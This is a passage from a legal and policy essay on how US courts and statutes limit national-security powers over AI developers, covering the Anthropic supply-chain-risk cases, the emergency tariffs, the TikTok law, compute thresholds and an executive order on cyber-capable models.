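Lin could examine all this because the government had filed the entire record publicly. If the government had classified the memorandum, Anthropic would have had much more trouble showing how little was in it.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on largely the same events. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found that the words of the 2018 act do not require a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in the case, sets out the reasoning in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On that reading, a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks manipulates the product so as to deny its use, whether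 it does so for China or out of conscience.

This reading is defensible, because Congress put "maliciously" before only one item in the list, and the 2018 act says "any person" where the older act says "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific words before it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson did so in her dissent. She used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, along with the act's legislative history, and concluded that Congress had meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor poses a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Software licences commonly restrict what customers may do, so the definition could cover many suppliers.

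The two courts also treated the facts differently. The D.C. Circuit found ample support for the designation because Claude's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once and a dispute had arisen over its use in an overseas military operation. Lin had examined incidents of this kind and found little substance in them. When Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation consisted of a conversation in which an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, questioned Claude's use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

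Katsas found it enough that these events left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. CCIA quotes the majority's view that national-security assessments call for "more deference". A deferential court can accept an official's uncertainty as evidence of a risk, and almost every AI model involves some uncertainty. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, the panel had asked at the hearing in May whether the black-box nature of Anthropic's systems justified the designation. If it did, the Pentagon could designate any developer of large models.

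The 2018 act normally requires officials to notify a supplier and hear its response before they decide, but it also lets them postpone both steps when national security is urgent. The D.C. Circuit held that prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards satisfied due process. Lin had found no urgency that would justify skipping a hearing, because the Pentagon tests each new Claude model and decides when to install it. Anthropic was able to object under the 2018 act, but it had to object to the department that had designated it, and MLex's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* reported that the department upheld its own decision.

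In April, the D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic's request to suspend the designation during the case. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the judges acknowledged "novel and difficult questions". They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage military technology during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The designation under the 2018 act therefore stayed in force for more than six months before a court decided whether it was lawful.

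The D.C. Circuit majority accepted that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's advocacy but found that the advocacy had not caused the exclusion. In the opinion, which Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces at length, the majority pointed out that the Pentagon had tolerated such advocacy for years and acted only when the contract talks failed. That sequence supports the majority's finding, but it does not explain why Hegseth went beyond ending the contract and announced a boycott by every military contractor.

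Anthropic's victory in California has not undone the exclusion under the 2018 act. The government argued that the two designations are distinct actions under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The full court had not announced a decision by November 20. That day Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would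 probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The government had also appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in Washington.

### The emergency tariffs

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) applies when the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad to the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The president may then block, regulate or prohibit many kinds of dealings in foreign-owned property, including imports. Presidents had used the act mainly for sanctions. In 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs on goods from most of the world, citing the power to "regulate" importation.

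The tariffs at first followed the usual pattern. The act does not define "unusual and extraordinary threat", and the president applied the term to a trade deficit that the United States had run every year since the 1970s. The government had a precedent in a 1975 appeals court decision that upheld a temporary import surcharge under similar wording in an older statute. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs during 2025, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals and raised more than $100 billion.

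On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held in Learning Resources v. Trump, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts concluded that a power to regulate imports does not include a power to tax them. He did not question the president's judgement that there was an emergency. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it normally mentions them explicitly and sets limits. No previous president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost fifty years.

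Roberts and two other justices also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress for actions of vast economic or political importance. The other three in the majority thought ordinary interpretation of the statute was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, arguing that tariffs are a traditional way of regulating imports and that the doctrine should not apply in foreign affairs.

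Trump announced a new 10% tariff the same day, under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974. That section caps the rate at 15% and the duration at 150 days unless Congress extends it. The president could therefore still tax imports temporarily, but he could no longer set whatever rate he chose or keep the tariffs for as long as the emergency lasted.

The ruling would give some help to an AI company in Anthropic's position in June. The company could accept, for the sake of argument, that its model was dangerous and still deny that answering a question over the internet is an "export". The ruling would help much less if the company's only argument was that officials had overestimated the danger.

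### The TikTok law

In August 2020 Trump had also used IEEPA to try to ban TikTok, the video app owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Federal judges stopped him, largely because IEEPA does not let the president regulate informational materials. In April 2024 Congress passed a law for that purpose, the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act.

The act's definition of a "foreign adversary controlled application" names ByteDance and TikTok, and covers their subsidiaries and successors. It covers another company only if that company lets users share content, has more than a million monthly users, and is controlled by a foreign adversary, which means China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. A 20% stake held by people or firms based in one of those countries is enough to count as control. The president must also determine that the company poses a significant threat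 to national security, after giving public notice and sending Congress a public report on the specific concern. Sites that exist mainly for product, business or travel reviews are exempt.

ByteDance had until January 19, 2025 to sell TikTok's American business. App stores and hosting companies that kept supporting the app after that would risk penalties of up to $5,000 per user. Two days before the deadline, the Supreme Court upheld the law as applied to TikTok, without dissent, in TikTok v. Garland. The justices accepted the government's prediction that China might use the app to collect data on some 170 million Americans, even if it had not yet done so. This was ordinary deference, but it gave no official any new power, because Congress had already chosen the target. The Court stressed that its ruling was narrow and declined to rely on classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not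 see, a decision Justice Neil Gorsuch welcomed in a separate opinion.

Although the law named its target, it also affected a product that few members of Congress probably had in mind. When TikTok went offline on the night of January 18, so did Marvel Snap, a card game made by an American studio, because a ByteDance subsidiary published it.

The larger problem was that the president did not enforce the law. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump did not certify this. On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, he told the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days, and he then repeatedly prolonged the pause. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured Apple, Google and other companies in writing that they had not broken the law. She argued that the act could not override the president's core powers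 over national security and foreign affairs. Officials usually invoke national security to do more than a statute allows, but in this case they invoked it to set aside a security statute that Congress had passed and the Supreme Court had upheld.

In September 2025 Trump determined that a planned joint venture would satisfy the act, and the deal closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the new company, below the act's threshold. Critics doubted that the arrangement also complied with the act's ban on cooperation over the app's recommendation algorithm, but the act lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies.

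### Why some limits held

In all three disputes, judges were slow to contradict the government about how serious a threat was. Lin came closest, on an unusually thin public record. The limits that held mostly concerned who could be a target or what an official could do to it. The Supreme Court could deny that "regulate" means "tax" without judging how serious drug trafficking was, and Lin could ask whether Anthropic was an adversary without knowing much about warfare. The corresponding words in the 2018 act, "any person" and "otherwise manipulate", gave the D.C. Circuit much less basis for limiting the Pentagon.

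The two Anthropic cases suggest that careful wording improves the odds of confining a power but does not settle the outcome. They are close to a controlled comparison, because the same secretary acted against the same company in the same week. The designation fell under the narrower definition and survived under the broader one. But the judges differed as well as the statutes. Lin's constitutional findings did not depend on the word "adversary", so she might well have ruled for Anthropic under the 2018 act too, and Henderson read the broader definition narrowly.

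The scale of the action probably matters too. The tariffs affected importers throughout the economy, so three justices demanded clear permission from Congress. An order against one AI company looks more like the designation, which the D.C. Circuit saw as causing a limited financial loss to one firm. Judges may therefore be less suspicious of a blocking order against a single developer, even if millions of people use its model.

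A limit in one statute also matters less if officials can switch to another. Trump replaced the IEEPA tariffs within hours, though only with temporary ones. Hegseth invoked two procurement statutes at once and lost under one, but Anthropic remained excluded under the other. Legislators can try to prevent this with a clause that makes one statute the only one officials can use.

### The case for broad wording

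Supporters of broad security powers make the serious argument that legislators cannot list threats nobody has thought of yet, and AI strengthens that argument. If Congress had written a blocking power in 2019 limited to the dangers people then associated with language models, the power might have covered fake news articles but missed automated hacking.

Precise rules are also easier to avoid, because people can see exactly what they cover. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, using numerical limits on their performance and on how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia soon began selling China the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the data exchange slowed to below the limit. Commerce closed the gap a year later by changing its regulations. If the limits had been in a statute, Congress would have had to change them, and it took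 more than three and a half years to replace the failed TikTok ban of 2020.

A narrow definition can also exclude a real danger because it doesn't cover the motive behind it. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital AI supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer's organisation, the America First Policy Institute, supports the administration's position, and Thayer filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. The objection is fair, because if Claude refuses an order in combat, the soldiers who depend on it are in the same trouble whether a Chinese agent or a principled engineer in San Francisco caused the refusal.

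But the Pentagon could have dealt with that danger by buying from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer said so at the May hearing, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026), and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The government replied that ordinary procurement rules would not keep Claude out of subcontractors' products. Lin found that Michael's memorandum did not mention this problem, and that existing rules on subcontractors appeared to address it. Both procurement statutes require the secretary to determine that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Hegseth recited these words, but nothing in the California record showed that anyone had considered an alternative.

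The possibility of unforeseen threats is a reason to describe the danger broadly, but a much weaker reason to leave the target, the permitted measures and the duration open. Rozenshtein, who called the June export letter "standardless", wanted Congress to supply meaningful standards and a defined process. The second route in the TikTok law is a modest example. It lets the president act against an app that did not exist when Congress voted, and decide what counts as a significant threat. But the president must first explain the concern publicly, and cannot use the act against a company under purely American control.

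## Selecting models by training compute and company size

Judges are more willing to enforce a limit on who can be targeted than to question claims of danger. American AI bills usually set that limit by training compute, covering models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. A judge can check whether a model exceeds this threshold without assessing how dangerous the model is, so the threshold should hold up well in court, though it is much less clear that it selects the right models.

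### Why drafters count operations

The figure comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report models above that threshold to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but legislators kept the figure.

Training compute works well as a legal criterion because developers have to plan it in advance. A company about to use tens of thousands of chips for months knows roughly how many operations the run will take. A threshold of 10^26 operations also spares small developers, because reaching it costs around $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. An Nvidia H100 chip running at a realistic 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the run needs about 70 million chip-hours.

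At the same prices, the AI Kill Switch Act's threshold of $100 million in training compute corresponds to about 7 × 10^25 operations, so the two thresholds are close for now. But chips keep getting cheaper, so a model of a given size could fall below a dollar threshold simply because its developer trained it later.

The standard estimate of training compute is:

> operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

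Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the computer does about two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more per weight to work out how to adjust the weights.

Suppose one company trains a model with 300 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × (3 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 operations, just under the threshold. A competitor trains a model of the same size on 60 trillion tokens, which takes 1.08 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold. The competitor's model was trained on a fifth more text and is probably slightly better, but the two models are otherwise the same.

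The formula counts only the weights that a model uses for each token. Many recent models use a small fraction of their weights per token, so a model with a trillion weights can take less compute to train than one with 300 billion.

### The FRONTIER Act's definition and tiers

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. (The text released by the bill's sponsors in the U.S. House of Representatives prints "10✖26", which is 260, but a court would probably read it as 10^26.) The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification by the developer. A company therefore can't avoid the definition by stopping the original run at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training later.

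Even with this rule, close cases depend on what counts as training. Suppose the company with the 9 × 10^25 model adds reinforcement learning, in which the model generates 5 trillion tokens of attempted solutions to problems and then trains on them. Training on the attempts adds 9 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.9 × 10^25. Generating them takes two operations per weight per token, which adds another 3 × 10^24 and brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26. The model is a frontier model only if computing "for" reinforcement learning includes generating the attempts. It probably does, but the bill is not explicit.

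The definition also leaves out compute that went into a different model. If a developer distils a large model into a small one, only the small model's own operations count.

The definition of a frontier model also leaves unclear when a model in training qualifies. The secretary may suspend the development of a frontier model, but the definition describes a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. On a literal reading, the secretary could not suspend a run planned for 5 × 10^26 operations until it was a fifth complete. The drafters probably meant to cover the whole run, since they define a frontier developer to include a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model.

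The bill then sorts frontier developers by size. To reach a higher tier, a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tier below.

| Tier | Gross revenue | AI development spending | Duties that could alert the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; publish a report on each new model |
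| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit; summarise risks from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier, which must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary within 72 hours |

The secretary may issue an emergency order against any frontier developer, whatever its size, so these tiers do not limit the blocking power. They do affect how likely the secretary is to hear of a danger in time. A laboratory that raises $12 billion and spends it all on one model stays in the bottom tier if it has no revenue. No verifier examines it, so the secretary depends largely on its own reports, whistleblowers or intelligence.

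### Two other bills with the same threshold

S. 2938, the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but it would bar even a harmless model above that threshold from the market until the developer joined the federal testing programme. Under the FRONTIER Act, the same model would stay on sale unless the secretary found, at least provisionally, an imminent catastrophic risk.

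Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in December 2024. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. It would have required developers to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations and notify a new office in the Commerce Department before release. The office would have had up to 90 days to review the model, and could have prohibited deployment if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

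Romney's bill had no revenue or spending tiers in its definitions, and it counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer. A graduate student who fine-tuned a covered model with published weights would therefore have faced the same review as the company that built it.

The 2024 bill also covered specialised models designed for subjects such as biology, chemistry or hacking. The FRONTIER Act leaves these out because it requires a foundation model to be designed for general use. Very few of them would have reached the 2024 bill's threshold anyway, because specialised models are small. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. Biden's order had addressed this by setting a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

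### What the threshold misses

Anthropic is surely among the "handful of companies" that Scott Franklin said the FRONTIER Act was for. In December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the further remark that "in many cases they used considerably less". It adds that, according to a clarification on Twitter, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so the FRONTIER Act's rule about later training would not bring these models under the Act. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure was consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more.

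An order under the FRONTIER Act requires both a frontier developer and a frontier model. If Anthropic has trained even one model using more than 10^26 operations, it is a frontier developer, but the secretary could not issue an order naming one of its smaller models.

The government could still restrict models below the threshold, and their developers may be worse off than if the bill covered them. The bill makes emergency orders the only way for the executive branch to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That limit does not apply to models below the threshold, so the Commerce Department could still send their developers is-informed letters. If training Fable 5 took fewer than 10^26 operations, the FRONTIER Act would neither have authorised the June order nor prevented it.

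A compute threshold will probably miss more models over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Five months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which uses 37 billion weights per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many, yet V3 did better than Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

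Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the average improvement at about sixfold a year. Suppose that a certain dangerous ability takes exactly 10^26 operations on the day a law passes. At that rate:

- after one year it takes 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations;
- after two years it takes 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24.

At the chip prices above, the cost falls from $140 million to about $4 million. Estimates of efficiency are uncertain, but the conclusion holds even if efficiency improves threefold a year rather than sixfold. At that rate, the same ability takes 1.1 × 10^25 operations after two years, a ninth of the threshold.

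Companies with more compute benefit from the same improvements, so the best models may often remain above 10^26. The threshold could therefore keep covering the leaders of the field for a while, which is the aim Franklin described, though Kaplan's disclosure casts doubt even on that. It will not prevent a particular kind of harm once a model below it can do the same damage.

### A threshold that can only rise

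The FRONTIER Act lets a new under secretary for AI security raise, but not lower, the compute threshold and the revenue and spending tiers by regulation. The under secretary must review them at least every two years and decide "whether an increase is warranted".

The bill does not let the under secretary set the compute threshold below the statutory 10^26, which fits badly with the bill's own criteria. The under secretary is supposed to set each threshold where it best separates models and developers that present catastrophic risk from those that do not, taking into account advances in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold. Two years after enactment, an official might conclude from the evidence that the right threshold was 3 × 10^24, but would have to leave it at 10^26. A later official could probably undo an earlier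 increase, but only down to that number.

Lowering the threshold further would take an act of Congress. If Congress took as long as it did to replace the failed TikTok ban, and the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, that compute would be about 500 times lower by the time the act passed.

The one-way rule sensibly stops officials from extending their own jurisdiction to start-ups, so a company with a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations can plan on staying outside the law. If chips become so cheap that hundreds of harmless companies train models above 10^26 operations, the under secretary can release them from the law's duties. But if the law covers too few companies, only Congress can extend it.

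### Large models that are not dangerous

The threshold also covers models that are no cause for concern. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, took between 4 × 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 operations. Claude models trained with at most a quarter of that compute have since surpassed it. Under the FRONTIER Act, Grok 3 would still count as a frontier model for as long as anyone used it, unless the under secretary raised the threshold above the compute used to train it.

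A developer could also use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a general model for translation and teaching, after removing material about weapons and hacking from the training text. If the filtering worked, the model might be much less dangerous than a smaller one trained on unfiltered text, but the definition would still cover it.

How much this matters depends on what each bill requires of covered companies. The FRONTIER Act would make the translation company publish a report on its model and tell the government about serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Those duties are modest for a company that has just spent a few hundred million dollars on training. The secretary could not block the model without a separate determination about danger. Under S. 2938, the company could not release the model until it had taken part in the testing programme.

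### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these objections. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), would use compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what to do about them. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), is more sceptical because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

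If compute is only a filter, setting the threshold for a blocking power too high is a worse error than setting it too low. A low threshold may cover harmless models, but the secretary must still find an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking one permanently. If the threshold is too high, the secretary cannot act against a dangerous model below it, however strong the evidence. This is a reason to set a low threshold for orders and a higher one for routine duties such as audits, which every covered company has to pay for whether or not its model is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act uses 10^26 for both.

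A low threshold, however, would make more developers depend on officials reading the danger test honestly, and officials have tended to read such tests broadly. Lowering the threshold also keeps it effective for less extra time than one might expect. The EU uses 10^25 for a presumption that developers can rebut, which is a tenth of the American figure. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, the gains offset that tenfold difference in about 15 months.

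So a fixed compute threshold needs regular adjustment, both up and down. The 2024 bill would have required the Commerce Secretary to recommend changes to Congress every two years, based on what models could do. The Secretary could have recommended a lower threshold, but it would have taken effect only if Congress adopted it. A middle course would let officials lower the threshold themselves after public notice, but not below a minimum set in the statute, such as 10^24. The minimum would limit how far officials could extend their own power.

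But if a compute threshold is lowered whenever a dangerous ability takes less compute to reach, it will eventually cover the small developers it was meant to exempt. After two years of sixfold improvement, it would have to cover training runs that cost $4 million, which many start-ups could afford.

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. A more efficient method usually gives a lower loss for the same compute, so a limit on loss would need less updating than a limit on compute.

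Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in response, but pointed out that loss doesn't measure what reinforcement learning adds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists some of the figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of overall ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, against 149 for o3. Developers can also change a model's loss by changing how they train or test it, and each company measures loss with its own code, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Legislators would need to create a common test before applying one limit to every company. Even then, a limit on loss might push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous.

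### Covering companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying rules to the companies that develop the most powerful models. The rules could apply, for example, to companies that spend above a set amount on AI research. A company that spends billions would then stay covered even if it learned to train a better model with less compute. The rules can also apply to the company's conduct as a whole, including what it does with models it never releases.

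California bill SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, takes roughly this approach. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), it covers developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months, including compute and staff pay, and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations. From April 2027, these companies could use only a set percentage of their compute for that research. For a set period after a frontier model's weights last changed, they also could not use the model to automate their own research, though they could train, test and sell it, and use it for safety and security. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

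SB 27 is meant to slow down AI development at the leading laboratories. Spending is a good way to identify those laboratories, but it is less useful for deciding which model to block. A small firm that trains a model with a dangerous ability using 4 × 10^25 operations meets SB 27's compute threshold but spends far too little to be covered. The FRONTIER Act also misses this firm, because its model used too little compute.

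Tests of company size also depend on accounting and on how a statute defines a company. The FRONTIER Act counts spending on security and evaluation towards its tiers, so a developer that evaluates its models more thoroughly moves a little closer to heavier duties. The bill combines the finances of a developer and its affiliates, but it defines affiliates only by control "through an intermediary", whereas statutes more commonly refer to direct or indirect control. Taken literally, this definition would exclude the revenue of a parent company that owned its AI laboratory directly, so a rich company could keep its laboratory in a lower tier. A court might well read the definition more broadly, but Congress could fix it by adding one word.

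Drafters could also join the compute and company-size tests with "or" instead of "and". An order could then reach any general-purpose model from a company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and any model from another developer that exceeds a low compute threshold. That would cover Anthropic's smaller models and the small firm's model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still miss a $4 million model from an unknown start-up, unless the threshold was so low that it also covered hundreds of harmless models.

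## Selecting models by what they can do

A small firm whose model took 4 × 10^25 operations to train stays outside the FRONTIER Act even if the model can break into power grids. Legislators could cover such a firm by naming the dangerous ability in the law instead of using training compute as a proxy for it. The law would then apply to any model with that ability, even if a new method let developers train it with less compute, but not to a huge model that only translates and teaches. However, drafters would have to define the ability without including useful work, and officials would have to measure it. The main American attempt so far, Executive Order 14409, concerns hacking, where useful and harmful work are unusually hard to tell apart.

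### Why repairing software takes the same skill as attacking it

Suppose a hospital's booking program sets aside memory for a name of up to 256 characters but never checks how long the name is. The extra characters of a longer name spill into neighbouring memory, where they can change which instruction the program runs next. A defender and an attacker do the same work to find the missing check. The defender then adds a line that rejects long names, while the attacker sends a name that makes the program run the attacker's code.

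A law that restricted writing exploits, the programs that use a flaw to break in, but not finding flaws would still affect defenders. Exploits take extra skill to write because modern operating systems have several defences against them, but defenders write them too. A maintainer with 300 reported bugs needs to know which ones an attacker could use, and a working exploit is the best evidence. Companies also hire penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. Repairs can also help attackers, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the flaw was, and attack customers who have not installed the update.

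The harm a skilled model does therefore depends partly on people with no connection to it. In his contribution to *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, Ferren pointed out that finding flaws is often the easy part for defenders, and that school districts and water plants struggle to install the patches. He also thought it would be difficult to build a model that customers want to buy but that cannot hack maliciously.

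### The 2013 control on intrusion software

Export-control officials faced this problem more than a decade ago. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to control. In December 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software". They were targeting companies such as Gamma International, which sold the spyware FinFisher, and Italy's Hacking Team. Governments had used such products against journalists and dissidents.

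The definition of intrusion software covered software that was specially designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that also extracted or altered data or made a program run instructions from outside. FinFisher fits that definition, but so do many of the exploits that defenders write. The members controlled the products that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, including technical explanations, but they did not control intrusion software itself.

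In May 2015 the US Commerce Department published a draft rule to put this into effect. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada. Commerce would normally have refused a licence for products that supported zero-day exploits, which attack flaws the software's maker does not yet know about.

Suppose a researcher in Ohio finds a flaw in a German company's product and privately explains how to exploit it, so that the company can test a repair. Under the draft rule, that explanation might well have needed a licence. Posting it on a public website would have been less safe but would not have needed one, because export controls generally do not apply to published information.

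Commerce received almost 300 comments, many of them objections from security companies and researchers. Google wrote that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Security teams at large companies work across borders, so engineers in California and Zurich might have needed permission to discuss an attack on their own employer. In September 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because the Wassenaar wording made it legally difficult to move exploits in and out of Japan.

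Commerce dropped the draft, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate. Katie Moussouris, who in 2026 argued that Fable's value to defenders outweighed the risk of its jailbreak, advised the American delegation. In 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control".

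The revised American rule took effect only in March 2022. It included a licence exception that covers most exports but generally excludes government users in countries such as China and Russia. The exception also excludes anyone the exporter knows will use the item to break into systems without permission.

The negotiators never found a description of the ability that didn't also cover defenders. They limited the control mainly by who would receive an item and for what purpose. Even when the wording covered the intended target, officials had to enforce it. Italy, for example, gave Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and didn't withdraw it until 2016.

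### What Executive Order 14409 covers

Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark (a standard set of tasks on which testers score models) for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likened this category to the dual-use technologies on the Wassenaar list.

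The order assigns "such a determination" to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), who must consult several other officials. The phrase could mean setting the threshold, applying it to a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets it as both, and objects that no outsider could then catch the director's mistakes.

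The order does not define a covered frontier model any further, and hacking is the only ability it mentions. A model that was poor at programming but could help someone make a pathogen would apparently not qualify. Nguyen would interpret the term much more broadly, to include scientific reasoning and autonomous operation, and would apply it to a whole system, including the software and data around the model. That would catch more dangers, but Nguyen warned that if officials draw the category too broadly, the evaluations will exhaust the few people who can do them.

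The order provides for three kinds of voluntary cooperation. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. And it can work with officials to choose those partners. Because the 30 days come before the release to partners, the public may have to wait longer. According to Ferren, an earlier version of the order that Trump nearly signed in May had a 90-day review.

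The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore cannot cite that section as authority for a licence, but the order does not ban licensing, because a later section preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws. Just Security argued in June that the administration could not lawfully require licences without a statute, and that courts would immediately frustrate any attempt that lacked plausible statutory backing. Commerce then cited an export-control statute in its order against Anthropic, and no court ruled on whether that statute was a plausible basis.

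The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the voluntary scheme amounts to licensing because companies saw what happened to Anthropic. When OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. OpenAI launched the model broadly in July, after the administration gave its approval. The episode is good evidence that companies treat a request almost as an order, but it can't be used to judge the ability category, because officials had not yet finished the framework that was supposed to define it.

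### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework on schedule but did not publish the seven-page document, which is dated July 31. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), people briefed at the White House on August 4 said that a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source told Axios in September that the government was in effect telling companies they would know when they were making a frontier model.

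That may be good enough for a voluntary scheme with a few participants. Anthropic did not need a definition to notice that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and a company that guesses wrong breaks no rule. If a statute used the same words to let officials block models, developers would not know whether they had to delay a product, and judges would have little basis for ruling that the statute did not cover a model.

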